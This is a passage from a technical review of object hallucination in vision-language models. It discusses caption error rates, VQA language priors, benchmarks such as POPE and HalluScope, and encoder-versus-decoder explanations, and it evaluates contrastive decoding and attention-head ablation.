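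A more serious rival explanation is the order in which models mention objects. They usually start with large, obvious ones and leave small, doubtful ones for later. Chen and colleagues tested this in October 2026 by asking models to describe the least obvious things first. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, false objects then appeared much earlier in the caption, and position no longer predicted well which objects were false, even among objects the model mentioned under both instructions. Under ordinary instructions, a randomly chosen false object came later than a randomly chosen real one 83% of the time in this model and 74% of the time in Qwen3-VL-8B, from 2025. A detector of false objects therefore has to correct for position before its success can count as evidence that it checks the image.

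Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, changed the context instead. They tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen-VL-Chat and MiniGPT-4, all from 2023. In one experiment they cropped each photograph to about the central third, and in another they put two true sentences about the image in the prompt and asked for other details. False objects appeared earlier in both cases. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the model runs out of things it can recognise and fills in the rest from context. But the result also fits the order-of-mention account, since the prompt had already mentioned the obvious objects and the crop had removed some of them.

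The clearest evidence that earlier text affects the rest of a caption comes from editing it. In *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) removed false objects from the second sentence of captions written by open models such as LLaVA-1.5-7B, then let the model continue. The later sentences had fewer false objects and more real ones than those in the unedited captions. The image was the same, so the change in the text must have caused the difference. It is less certain that the edit worked by removing a companion object's influence, because a replacement sentence can also lead the caption to a different part of the picture.

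However, errors can become less common near the end of a caption. In *Where Do Long Captions Fail?*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared six models' captions of 198 images with detailed human descriptions. The models were Qwen-Plus, two sizes each of Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, and LLaVA-1.5-7B. In all six, sentences that contradicted the human description were more common in the middle of the caption than in the first quarter, by an average of ten percentage points. Three of the models had fewer such sentences in the last quarter than in the first.

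Filler, such as remarks about a calm atmosphere, did increase towards the end. The share of sentences that matched nothing in the human description, right or wrong, rose from 10% in the first quarter to 28% in the last. This is compatible with the rising rate in the table, because a sentence about atmosphere names no object and so lowers the error rate per sentence without making the remaining object mentions more likely to be correct.

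Long captions are more likely to contain an error somewhere simply because they are longer. The risk of error per object also rises through the caption, for at least two other reasons. The words already written influence which objects are mentioned next, and models tend to leave doubtful objects until last. Nobody has yet measured how much each contributes.

### Caption errors in models of 2025 and 2026

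Many papers from 2026 still report CHAIR for old models. Xiao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Not Blind but Silenced*, found that 48.3% of LLaVA-1.5's captions mentioned an absent object and that 14.1% of all mentioned objects were absent. For LLaVA-NeXT, the rates were 40.7% and 12.1%. *SAKED* (2026) gives similar averages for five open models, 42.8% of captions and 11.0% of objects. These rates are far higher than those from 2018, partly because the captions are much longer.

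Chen and colleagues also tested newer models. Of the objects Qwen3-VL-8B mentioned, 20.8% were absent from the image, compared with 15.1% for Gemma-4-E4B, a small model from 2026. These figures aren't comparable with Xiao and colleagues' because Chen and colleagues count only the first mention of each object. By the same count, the rate for LLaVA-1.5-7B is 25.1%, so the newer models do better, but by less than their general progress might suggest.

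The best evidence for frontier models comes from human checking. For *HalDec-Bench*, Saito, Shinoda and colleagues (2026) had people check captions sentence by sentence. About 26.5% of sentences were wrong for ShareGPT, an older captioner, and 6.5% for a 2025 frontier model, which they identify as GPT-5 in one passage and Gemini 3 Pro in another. If errors were independent, about half of all ten-sentence captions would still contain at least one error at the 6.5% rate.

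Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DetailVerifyBench*, had annotators correct long captions by Gemini 3 Pro, 200 for each of five kinds of image. The last column is calculated from their counts:

| Kind of image | Average words | Captions with an error | Errors per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature photographs | 148 | 26% | 2.3 |
| Charts | 197 | 41% | 4.9 |
| Screenshots | 196 | 68% | 7.0 |
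| Film posters | 257 | 90% | 11.2 |
| Film frames | 214 | 88% | 14.3 |

The images were chosen because they were likely to cause errors, so the percentages overstate ordinary error rates. Errors per word vary sixfold, so the kind of image matters far more here than caption length.

Few of these errors are reports of absent objects, like the missing sink. Spatial relations were the main problem in film frames and posters, and misread text was the main problem in charts and screenshots. Saito and colleagues likewise found that wrong attributes, such as colour or texture, were the most common error for many models. A frontier model's overall error rate is therefore a poor measure of its co-occurrence prior.

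### From correlation to cause

When a caption correctly names a stove but also names a sink that isn't in the photograph, the word "stove" may have prompted "sink". Or the cupboards and worktop in the photograph may have suggested both words independently. Counting how often objects occur together in finished captions gives the same result in both cases. The count can show that false objects tend to suit the scene rather than appear at random, but it can't show how they got into the text.

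*Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) finds that in 5,000 descriptions by Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model from 2025, words for absent objects depend less on the image than words for present ones. This is evidence against the main cause being that the model mistakes one object for another, because a model that took a steel hob cover for a sink would be relying on the image. The finding is consistent with an overweighted prior, but also with an encoder that passes on too little detail for the decoder to use.

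Saito and colleagues used Llama 4, an open model from 2025, to score caption sentences paired with randomly chosen images. The model gave the wrong sentences higher probabilities than the correct ones. This suggests that the wrong sentences are often more natural to write, though it doesn't prove that their naturalness caused the errors.

Chen and colleagues kept the caption but replaced the photograph with plain grey. If the model still predicts the same false object at the same place in the caption, the preceding words are enough to produce it. The model still predicted some of the false objects, but not others. Even for those it still predicted, the image may have contributed, because a model with access to the photograph wrote the preceding words. Training on images altered to provoke false reports is a more direct test of cause.

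Captions are also limited as evidence because a model that leaves a sink out of its caption might still say there is one if asked.

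## Absent objects in answers to questions about images

In visual question answering (VQA), a model receives a picture and a question and returns a short answer. By 2015, researchers had noticed that models could often answer without the picture, and were using VQA questions to study learned expectations.

### Answering from the question alone

The main dataset of the time, also called VQA, had about 614,000 questions that people wrote while looking at photographs. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) showed in *Making the V in VQA Matter* that a model could often answer correctly without using the photographs. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions that began "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those that began "How many". Answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" scored 87%. People seldom ask "Is there a clock tower in the picture?" unless they can see one,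 so a question about an object was good evidence that the object was there.

A model that received only the questions scored 48.2%. The best model that also received the photographs scored 60.4%.

Goyal and colleagues built VQA v2 to make the answers depend more on the photographs. Most of its questions come with two similar photographs, each with a different answer. Workers looked at 24 photographs similar to the original and picked one for which the question still made sense but the answer changed. *Yin and Yang* (2015) had used the same idea for yes/no questions about clip-art scenes. A model without access to the scenes gives the same answer for both scenes in a pair, so it scores zero if credit requires getting both right.

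Models trained on the original dataset scored six to seven points lower on the balanced one. The best model fell from 60.4% to 54.2%, and the question-only model from 48.2% to 41.4%. Some of the drop may have occurred because the new pictures were harder, since the workers chose them from near matches.

VQA v2 also lacks counterexamples to many of the strongest expectations. Workers found no suitable photograph for 22% of the questions. A typical case was "What color is the banana?", because few of the photographs show a banana that isn't yellow. Workers also couldn't pair "What is the woman doing?" with a picture that has no woman in it, because the question had to make sense for the picture. The dataset therefore can't be used to test what a model does when a question assumes something that isn't in the picture.

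In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) kept the same images but made different answers common in training and testing. They grouped questions by their first few words and correct answer, then put each group entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. In one version, the most frequent answer to "What sport" questions is tennis in the training set and skiing in the test set. They called the resulting dataset VQA-CP, for "changing priors".

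All six systems tested scored far lower on this split than on the ordinary one. The strongest, which had won the field's 2016 competition, fell from 59.7% to 36.3% overall and from 77.9% to 41.0% on yes/no questions. Random guessing would score about 50% on yes/no questions, so the model must have learned answer patterns that the test set reversed.

VQA-CP penalises any use of the training frequencies, even where Bayes' rule justifies it because a picture is unclear, so the size of the drop doesn't measure how much of the reliance was excessive. But later systems had the same problem. *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering* (2022) tested models built on the Transformer, the network design behind today's assistants, and every one of them lost at least 22% between VQA v2 and VQA-CP.

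### Choosing which absent object to ask about

These datasets cover many kinds of question, from sports to colours. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) tested only whether an object is present. Their benchmark, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), has six questions about each of 500 COCO photographs, such as "Is there a car in the image?" For each photograph, three of the six objects are present and three are absent.

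Li and colleagues chose the absent objects in three ways. In the random condition, they picked at random from the COCO object categories missing from the photograph. In the popular condition, they picked the missing objects that are most frequent in the whole dataset. In the adversarial condition, they picked the missing objects that most often appear with the objects in the photograph. For a photograph of a kitchen without a sink, the questions might be about a giraffe, a person and a sink, respectively.

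The photographs and the questions about present objects are the same in all three, so any real difference in accuracy comes from the choice of absent object. The table shows how often five open models from 2023 wrongly said "yes" to an absent object, calculated from the published scores:

| Model | Random | Popular | Co-occurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 16.5% | 31.2% | 44.6% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 27.0% | 45.8% | 50.1% |
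| LLaVA | 90.9% | 94.9% | 98.3% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 92.9% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| MultiModal-GPT | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |

The useful measure of the co-occurrence prior is the gap between the first and last columns:

$$\text{gap} = P(\text{yes} \mid \text{co-occurring, absent}) - P(\text{yes} \mid \text{random, absent})$$

Total accuracy also depends on how often the model misses objects that are present and how readily it says "yes" to anything. InstructBLIP was the most accurate of the five models and had the largest gap, 28 points. MultiModal-GPT said "yes" to nearly every question. Its accuracy was 50% and its gap almost zero, so its errors can't show whether co-occurrence affects its answers. The gap is informative only when a model rarely says "yes" to random objects, because a model that already says "yes" to 99% of them can hardly say it more often for expected ones.

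In the popular condition, InstructBLIP's rate had already risen by 15 points and MiniGPT-4's by 19, because models tend to report people and chairs in any image. Compared with this second baseline, choosing objects that co-occur with the contents of the photograph added 13 points for InstructBLIP and only four for MiniGPT-4. These increases may understate the effect of the co-occurrence prior, because Li and colleagues ranked co-occurring objects by raw frequency rather than by PMI, so many of the top-ranked objects are also the most frequent overall.

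Their count of false objects in captions fits the same pattern. In photographs with a dining table, the ten objects that most often accompany dining tables made up 56% to 66% of the false objects, depending on the model. But across all photographs, the ten most common objects already made up 42% to 55% of the false objects.

Captions and answers can give very different impressions of the same model, because it may say "yes" to objects that it wouldn't mention in a caption. At most 19% of the objects in LLaVA's captions were absent, yet it said "yes" to 98% of the absent companions it was asked about. InstructBLIP did confirm all 664 objects that it had mentioned in captions, and it had mentioned none of the 1,303 that it denied.

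Li and colleagues also argue that POPE is steadier than CHAIR, because rewording the prompt hardly changed LLaVA's F1 score. F1 combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of present objects that the model confirms). LLaVA was a poor choice for this test because its four scores were between 66.7% and 68.7%, and a model that always says "yes" gets 66.7% however the question is worded.

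### Errors in the labels

POPE takes its correct answers from COCO's annotations, which contain mistakes. Among objects labeled absent, an expected one is more likely than a random one to be in the photograph, perhaps half hidden in the background. A model that spots it is marked wrong, which makes the gap between expected and random objects look larger than it is.

Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, had two people recheck every label. In the random condition, 0.3% of the objects labeled absent were present and 1.3% were ambiguous. In the co-occurrence condition, 2.2% were present and 7.3% were ambiguous. Errors were more common among objects labeled present, where 9.3% of the labels were wrong and 13.8% were ambiguous. For example, annotators had mistaken a scooter for a motorcycle and parsley for broccoli.

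Neuhaus and Hein then rescored 17 open models, mostly from 2024 and early 2025, with the ambiguous questions left out. These are the average rates of false "yes" answers, calculated from their counts:

| Absent object | Original labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.8% | 4.8% |
| Popular | 9.1% | 8.6% |
| Co-occurring | 14.7% | 13.0% |

The average gap shrinks from about 12 points to about 8. Each of the 17 models still has a positive gap, ranging from 2 points for PaliGemma2-3B to 20 for a version of InternVL2.5-26B. The random rate rises because the corrected set has about 140 new "no" questions, such as one about a "motorcycle" that is really a scooter. Models that answer "yes" to those are probably confusing similar-looking objects, which has little to do with co-occurrence.

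In this work, average accuracy also hides the effect of the prior. With the original labels, InternVL2.5-8B and InternVL2.5-78B have almost the same average accuracy, 89.2% and 89.4%. But the smaller model's false "yes" rate rises from 3% on random objects to 23% on co-occurring ones, while the larger model's rises from 1% to 7%. The larger model's average accuracy is barely higher because it answers "no" more often for objects that COCO lists as present, and many of those labels are wrong.

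Even with corrected labels, POPE covers only COCO's 80 kinds of object. In *DASH*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) searched billions of web images for pictures that make a model report an absent object. They found about 950,000 across PaliGemma and two LLaVA-NeXT models, covering 380 kinds of object. Co-occurrence readily explains some of the errors, such as reports of ptarmigans in pictures of bare mountainsides and cellos in pictures of sheet music. Others are much harder to explain this way, such as reports of leopards in pictures of beads. Some beads are called "leopard beads", so the models may have learned the link from the name rather than from photographs showing both. Because the search looks for failures, it can't show how common they are.

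### Questions that take the object for granted

Unlike POPE's neutral questions, users' questions often suggest whether the object is there. In April 2026, *When Prompts Override Vision* introduced HalluScope, a benchmark that compares the two kinds of question on the same photographs.

To choose the expected absent object, a program first lists the objects in each photograph and calculates the PMI of every pair across the collection. It then scores each missing object *c* by its total association with the objects *s* in photograph *I*:

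$$\mathrm{score}_I(c) = \sum_{s \in I} \max(\mathrm{PMI}(c,s),\, 0)$$

The highest-scoring object that passes a check for absence becomes the expected absent object. For a baseball scene with a bat, a belt and sunglasses, it was a baseball cap. The model then answers four questions. Three ask whether the picture contains a particular object: a bat (present), a statue (absent, chosen at random) and a baseball cap (absent but expected). The fourth, "What logo appears on the baseball cap worn by the batter?", assumes the cap is there, and the model has to reject that assumption to answer correctly.

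The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five open models released between 2023 and 2025. In each cell, the first figure is for objects from COCO's annotations and the second for a wider range of objects that a detection program found.

| Model | Present | Random, absent | Expected, absent | Expected, absent and presupposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 98.6 / 96.9 | 94.1 / 91.7 | 64.9 / 73.3 | 41.6 / 47.0 |
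| Molmo-7B-D | 97.5 / 97.7 | 85.6 / 76.5 | 61.2 / 59.5 | 29.1 / 23.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 92.5 / 94.1 | 97.9 / 95.2 | 86.8 / 83.8 | 59.3 / 56.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.0 / 95.2 | 97.2 / 94.0 | 81.5 / 79.5 | 64.8 / 64.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.8 / 94.9 | 91.1 / 87.2 | 54.6 / 62.4 | 6.3 / 5.4 |

Accuracy is 11 to 37 points lower on questions about absent objects that would be expected in the scene than on questions about random absent objects. POPE measures this gap. Accuracy drops by another 15 to 57 points when the question presupposes that the object is present, and this second drop is larger than the first in nine of the ten comparisons. LLaVA-1.5 rejects the presupposition only about one time in 17.

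The main objection to treating co-occurrence as the leading cause of false reports is that the wording of a question may cause more of them than the contents of the scene. If so, a model that reports an absent object in a kitchen may often be agreeing with what the user's question suggests, rather than adding an object that kitchens usually contain.

The objection also has a gap, because every presupposing question concerns an *expected* object. No question presupposes the statue, for example by asking what it is made of, so the table can't show how much harm a presupposition does when nothing in the scene suggests the object. A model might describe the logo on an absent baseball cap but still answer that there is no statue. The questions also differ in answer format, since the first three require a yes or no and the fourth is open-ended.

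Other results from the same work suggest that the two errors are separate. Additional training of the kind Peng and colleagues developed for captions raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on expected absent objects from 58.5% to 65.4%, but left its score on presupposing questions at about 5%. In one configuration, a different method, Antidote, raised the score on presupposing questions from 6% to 82%, while accuracy on expected absent objects fell slightly, to 53.9%. If both errors came from one overweighted expectation, a method that greatly reduced one should also have reduced the other.

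Giving some weight to a presupposition is also reasonable. As the clock tower question showed, people usually ask about things they can see, so a question about a cap is some evidence of a cap. That evidence might justify answering "I can't make out a cap", but not naming the logo, because the model would be claiming to see something it has not seen. Newer models may be improving. A Qwen3-VL model from 2025 rejected 81.6% of the presuppositions, compared with about 64% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

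High scores on present and random objects do not establish that the models see well enough, though the paper relies on them to attribute errors on expected absent objects mainly to learned co-occurrence. A model with poor vision and sensible expectations would also do well on present and random objects. It could reject a statue at a baseball game because statues are rare there, and accept a bat because bats are common. The benchmark even selects the present object for its strong association with the expected one. Such a model would fail on the expected absent object, where it would need good vision. The gap in scores shows that expectation influences the answer, but not that the model gives it more weight than it should.

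Qwen2-VL-7B's lead on expected absent objects also calls for some caution. The check for absence used the same model in doubtful cases, so some of the labels reflect its own output.

### Swapping one object in the picture

A gap in accuracy between questions about expected objects and questions about random ones doesn't show that co-occurrence causes the errors, because the objects also differ in other ways, such as size and how easily they blend in. Xu and colleagues tried to measure the causal effect with Causal-HalBench, a benchmark that pairs original photographs with edited ones. In their causal diagram, co-occurrence in the training data affects both what appears in a picture and how the model answers, so the two can be associated even if the model doesn't use the picture. Editing the picture, for example by replacing a skier with a bear, is meant to break that link. They estimate the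 effect as the change in accuracy between the original and the edited picture. The benchmark has 757 original photographs, 1,387 edited ones and 9,709 questions.

Removing the person made most of the nine models only slightly less likely to report an absent snowboard. The edits also test whether models miss objects that are present. The skis are in both versions of the picture, but they are less expected without a person above them. Accuracy on such objects fell in all nine models, by 1.8 points in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 3.6 in GPT-4o and 8.1 in Gemini 1.5 Pro. *ORIC* (2025) shows GPT-4o making both errors. In a picture of an office, it recognised the mouse but missed an out-of-place train, and in a baseball scene it correctly said there was no car but reported a sports ball that wasn't there.

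Editing damage could explain some of the missed skis. The editing program redraws an area somewhat larger than the person, so it may blur or cover part of the skis. Xu and colleagues discarded poor images by hand and used CLIP to confirm that the new region looks more like a bear than a person, but neither step rules out damage to the skis.

The paper also suggests that newer models may be more susceptible to co-occurrence, partly because Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed to recognise 27% of the inserted objects while the older LLaVA-NeXT-8B missed only 7%. But its figures point to a simpler explanation, that Qwen2.5-VL-7B often answers "no" whatever the object. It also missed 30% of the ordinary objects in the unedited photographs, and it correctly rejected 98% of the absent ones.

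### Stated beliefs and cropped pictures

In *DO-Bench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) set out to separate errors of perception from errors that come from context. They used an image generator to make 124 everyday scenes, each with one odd object that is easy to overlook. An edited version of each scene lacks one typical object.

The experiments vary the image and the text given to the model. The image is the full scene, a crop around the odd object and its neighbours, or a crop of the object alone. The question comes either by itself or after a sentence such as "I suspect there is no [object] in the image". Stronger versions replace "I suspect" with "I believe" or "I am certain".

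Wang and colleagues call this second factor the contextual prior, but it is a user's mistaken claim rather than a co-occurrence prior. Only the questions without such a claim test whether the scene itself suggests the missing object, and the main scores combine results from both kinds of question.

The perception score is 100 minus the average percentage of cropped objects that the model misses. The robustness score falls as a model makes more errors across the four strengths of statement. Here are six of the 17 models:

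| Model | Perception | Robustness to stated beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B (2023) | 89.1 | 8.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (2023) | 67.9 | 21.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B (2025) | 81.1 | 61.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 88.7 | 81.5 |
| GPT-5.2 (2025) | 87.5 | 84.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (2025) | 92.7 | 91.5 |

InstructBLIP's perception score matches GPT-5.2's but overstates how well it recognises objects. The object is present in every question that counts towards this score, so a model that always says "yes" would get 100. The published accuracy figures also imply that the mix of questions varied, and that "yes" was the right answer to 60% of them for some models and about two thirds for others. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but the 76-point difference in robustness, or how well a model resists being talked out of what it sees, is too large for these problems to explain.

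In four InternVL2.5 models, closer crops reduced the number of missed objects at every strength of statement, and stronger statements increased that number at every crop. Barua and colleagues found a similar result in an experiment with damaged text and images.

HalluScope and DO-Bench both find that the text around a question can change the answer a great deal while the picture stays the same. Causal-HalBench does not test this, but the small effect of its swaps is consistent with it. These results come mostly from small open models. HalluScope's main comparison has no commercial models, and the two in Causal-HalBench, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, date from 2024. Only DO-Bench includes commercial models that were current in early 2026, and those were much harder to mislead with a false statement than any of the open models.

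## Whether the model fails to see or fails to use what it sees

When a model reports a sink in a kitchen that has none, the error may arise before or after the image features reach the language decoder. The vision encoder may have lost the detail that would rule out a sink, leaving the decoder with little to rely on except the co-occurrence prior. Or the features may show an unbroken counter clearly enough, and the decoder writes "sink" anyway. The prior contributes in both cases, but the decoder gives it too much weight only in the second.

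The two accounts predict different experimental results. If the encoder has lost the detail, no test of its output can tell whether there is a sink, and a better encoder should reduce false reports. Any change to the decoder that reduces false reports of sinks would also make it miss more real ones. If the encoder's output retains the detail, a simple classifier that reads this output should be right where the model is wrong, and some change inside the decoder should remove false reports of sinks without missing more real ones.

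An intermediate possibility is that the encoder's output contains the detail in a form the decoder never learned to use. A classifier trained to find the detail could then succeed where the decoder fails. The 95% accuracy that Vo and colleagues' classifier reached on leg counts is compatible with this.

### Testing the encoder on the decoder's mistakes

*NoLan* (February 2026) makes the most direct comparison. Ren and colleagues took the POPE questions about randomly chosen objects that LLaVA-1.5 had answered wrongly and tested its vision encoder alone on them. The encoder comes from CLIP, which also has a matching text encoder, so a picture can be compared with a phrase such as "A photo of a sink" by measuring how closely their vectors point in the same direction. This test gave the right answer on 83% of the questions. Ren and colleagues conclude that the encoder detects the objects and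 that false reports come mainly from the language prior in the decoder.

The 83% accuracy is much weaker evidence than it looks. The test's precision was 83.7% and its recall 98.3%, which together with the accuracy imply that about 82% of the questions were about objects that were in the photograph but that LLaVA had said were absent. A test that always answered "present" would have scored 82%, and this one answered "present" about 96% of the time.

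The remaining 18% or so are the false reports, where LLaVA said that an absent object was there. The encoder test got only about 15% of these right, so it usually made the same mistake as the full model, which if anything suggests that the error starts in the encoder. But a stricter cut-off for a match might have done better, and the test compares one vector for the whole image, whereas LLaVA's decoder receives a vector for each patch. The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether the encoder can register that a sink is missing.

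### Comparing answers with and without the image

Ren and colleagues next measured how much the image changed LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers. They compared the decoder's probabilities given the image and the question, *p* with the subscript *m*, with its probabilities given the question alone, *p* with the subscript *u*. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_m \,\|\, p_u) = \sum_y p_m(y)\,\log\frac{p_m(y)}{p_u(y)}$$

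This measure is zero if the image makes no difference and grows as the two sets of probabilities move apart. It averaged 1.20 for correct answers and 0.46 for wrong ones, or 0.58 and 0.28 with the two sets swapped. *BUZZY* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions about images, shows the same pattern on three benchmarks, using a related measure.

The image had less influence on the wrong answers. Ren and colleagues take this as a sign that the language prior dominated, and it probably did, but the result doesn't show why. The divergence between answers with and without the image would also be small if the encoder passed on nothing useful about the object. Most of these errors are again denials of objects that were present, so the averages mainly describe missed objects.

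The paper's theoretical argument doesn't help separate the accounts either. It defines a hallucination as an answer almost independent of the image, so low divergence and hallucination are nearly the same thing by definition. A model that mistakes a steel hob cover for a sink is relying heavily on the image, so its false report wouldn't count as a hallucination.

### Subtracting what the model expects

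If expectation causes the errors, subtracting it should remove them. This is the idea of contrastive decoding, which researchers first developed for text-only models. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, adapted it to images. The model runs twice at every step, once with the real image and once with a degraded copy, and the system combines the two logits for each word:

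$$l_{\text{new}} = (1+a)\,l_{\text{image}} - a\,l_{\text{degraded}}$$

The number *a* sets the strength of the correction. The formula amounts to taking the ordinary logit and adding *a* times the amount by which the clear image raised it. A word that scores well whatever the image shows gains little, and a word that depends on the image gains a lot. Suppose the kitchen has no sink, *a* is 1, and the decoder is choosing between two words:

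| Word | With the image | With the degraded image | New logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| sink | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2 × 3.0 − 2.8 = 3.2 |
| counter | 2.6 | 1.0 | 2 × 2.6 − 1.0 = 4.2 |

The correction moves "counter" ahead of "sink". If these were the only candidates, "sink" would have had a probability of 60% before the correction, and "counter" would have 73% after it.

As Leng and colleagues added random noise to a photograph of a black banana, the model's probability for "black" fell, while the usual "yellow" and "green" became relatively more likely. With noisy COCO photographs, models also reported more of the objects that are common in COCO and, when the picture included a dining table, more of the objects that often appear with one. This is good evidence that co-occurrence priors take over when the image is poor, but weaker evidence about errors on clear photographs.

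*NoLan* removes the image from the second run altogether. In the basic version *a* is always 1. In the other version, NoLan-Plus, it depends on γ, the average of the KL divergences in the two directions:

$$a = 0.8\left(\tanh\frac{1}{\gamma} + 1\right)$$

The correction is meant to be stronger when the image has had little influence, but in practice it hardly varies. With the average divergences above, *a* is about 1.45 for correct answers and 1.59 for wrong ones.

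### When the subtraction removes true statements

The correction can also go wrong. *CONCOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) states that contrastive decoding moves a true word up relative to a false one only if the clear image raised the true word's logit by more than the false word's. In the table, the image raised the logit for "counter" by 1.6 and for "sink" by 0.2.

Now suppose the kitchen does have a sink, and a steel kettle that looks like a toaster. The logit for "sink" is 4.0 with the image and 3.5 without it, because a kitchen suggests a sink anyway. The logit for "toaster" is 3.6 with the image and 1.6 without. Greedy decoding would correctly choose "sink". After the subtraction, the logits are 4.5 for "sink" and 5.6 for "toaster", so the model reports the absent toaster instead of the real sink. The subtraction penalises true statements that were expected, and it amplifies errors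 that come from the image.

Leng and colleagues added an adaptive plausibility constraint, which keeps a word as a candidate only if its original probability is at least a set fraction, by default a tenth, of the most probable word's. This stops the subtraction from promoting nonsense, but it wouldn't rule out the toaster, which was already a strong candidate.

*NoLan*'s own results show the loss of true statements. For InstructBLIP-7B, a 2023 model, the published precision and recall on random POPE objects imply that the basic version cut false "yes" answers from about 18% to 2.5%. But the model also confirmed fewer of the objects that were present, 73.6% instead of 79.2%, and only 68.9% with *a* at 3. Denying a sink that is in the image is also a false report, but a count of hallucinated objects won't include it.

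### Where the gains come from

On paper the gains from contrastive decoding are large. These are Ren and colleagues' accuracy figures for LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE's COCO photographs:

| Decoding | Random objects | Popular objects | Co-occurring objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 83.3% | 81.9% | 79.0% |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 87.7% | 85.4% | 80.9% |
| NoLan-Base | 86.7% | 85.6% | 83.2% |
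| NoLan-Plus | 87.1% | 85.8% | 83.8% |

Across three models from 2023 (LLaVA-1.5, Qwen-VL and InstructBLIP) and three collections of photographs, NoLan-Plus raised accuracy by 1.6 to 8.4 points. If it worked by removing the co-occurrence prior, it should have helped most with co-occurring objects. For LLaVA on COCO, the gain was slightly larger for co-occurring objects (4.9 points) than for random ones (3.8). For Qwen-VL, it was smaller for co-occurring objects in all three collections. Much of the gain must therefore come from something other than removing the prior.

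A likely explanation is the baseline. With ordinary sampling, a model that gives the right answer a probability of 70% still gets the question wrong 30% of the time. When the question alone favours neither "yes" nor "no", the subtraction doubles the gap between their logits. This has the same effect as lowering the temperature to 0.5 and raises the 70% to 84%. The model samples the wrong answer less often, but the answer it ranks first doesn't change.

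Greedy decoding removes all of those slips without contrastive decoding. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that LLaVA-1.5-7B scores 85.5% on POPE's COCO questions with greedy decoding. NoLan-Plus averages 85.6% over the three columns above. The figures come from separate experiments, but they leave very little improvement for suppressing language priors to explain.

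Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, had already raised this objection to earlier contrastive methods. They attribute the gains on POPE largely to a crude shift of all answers in one direction and to the plausibility constraint, which makes sampling behave like greedy search. Bendre and colleagues extended the test to captions. The table shows the share of captions that mention an absent object:

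| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5-7B (2023) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) | InternVL3-8B (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| Plausibility constraint alone | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

The constraint works better without the contrast than with it, and greedy decoding works best. When Bendre and colleagues replaced the contrastive correction in LLaVA with random numbers of a similar size, the rate fell to 51.4%.

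Some evidence points the other way. *Watch Closely* (Ma, Yan and colleagues, 2025) also used greedy decoding as a baseline on COCO. Visual contrastive decoding raised accuracy on popular objects by about four points in LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT, but not in InstructBLIP. On co-occurring objects, where the prior should matter most, it changed accuracy by 0.3 points or less in all three models.

This shows that the subtraction doesn't isolate expectation, not that expectation is harmless. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, Bendre and colleagues found that visual contrastive decoding pushed 96.5% of the false "yes" answers further towards "yes", almost as strongly as it pushed the true ones. This happened because the decoder could still extract much of the information about the object from the noisy image. That information appears in both runs, so it largely cancels.

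One result from the same work favours the decoder account. Bendre and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal state, on each layer of LLaVA's decoder. From layer 8 of 32, a probe could tell whether the object was in the photograph, and the false "yes" had formed by layer 12. So the decoder seems to hold information that could have corrected some of its answers. However, a probe is trained on the right answers, and it can pick up a signal that the model's later layers cannot use.

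### Switching off parts of the decoder

A more convincing way to show that the decoder is at fault is to change something inside it and see the error disappear. Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026) did this for errors caused by a misleading prompt in *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision–Language Models*. They tested three open models from 2024 and 2025, each with about seven billion parameters: LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro.

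Researchers first asked each model how many objects a picture showed, and kept only the pictures it counted correctly. They then asked it to describe more objects than were there, for example four waterlilies when there were three. With two to four objects in the picture, the models accepted the false number in roughly 20% to 40% of cases. With more than four, they did so in up to 80% or 90%. One model described fifty-nine cats in a picture of nine. Since the models had already counted these pictures correctly, failure to see the objects can't be the main explanation. It may still contribute, because the models were also less confident of the larger counts when asked neutrally.

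Rudman and colleagues then looked for the attention heads responsible. An attention head is a small component that lets the computation at one position in the text draw on other positions, including the image. They switched heads off one at a time, by replacing each head's contribution with its average, and recorded which ones turned the false count into the true one. They then switched off the most effective heads together, three in Qwen2-VL and ten in each of the others:

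| Model | False count repeated, before | After | True count given, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 42.6% | 1.4% | 45.7% | 77.8% |
| Qwen2-VL | 56.5% | 3.2% | 37.7% | 70.7% |
| Janus-Pro | 64.1% | 10.2% | 30.5% | 70.9% |

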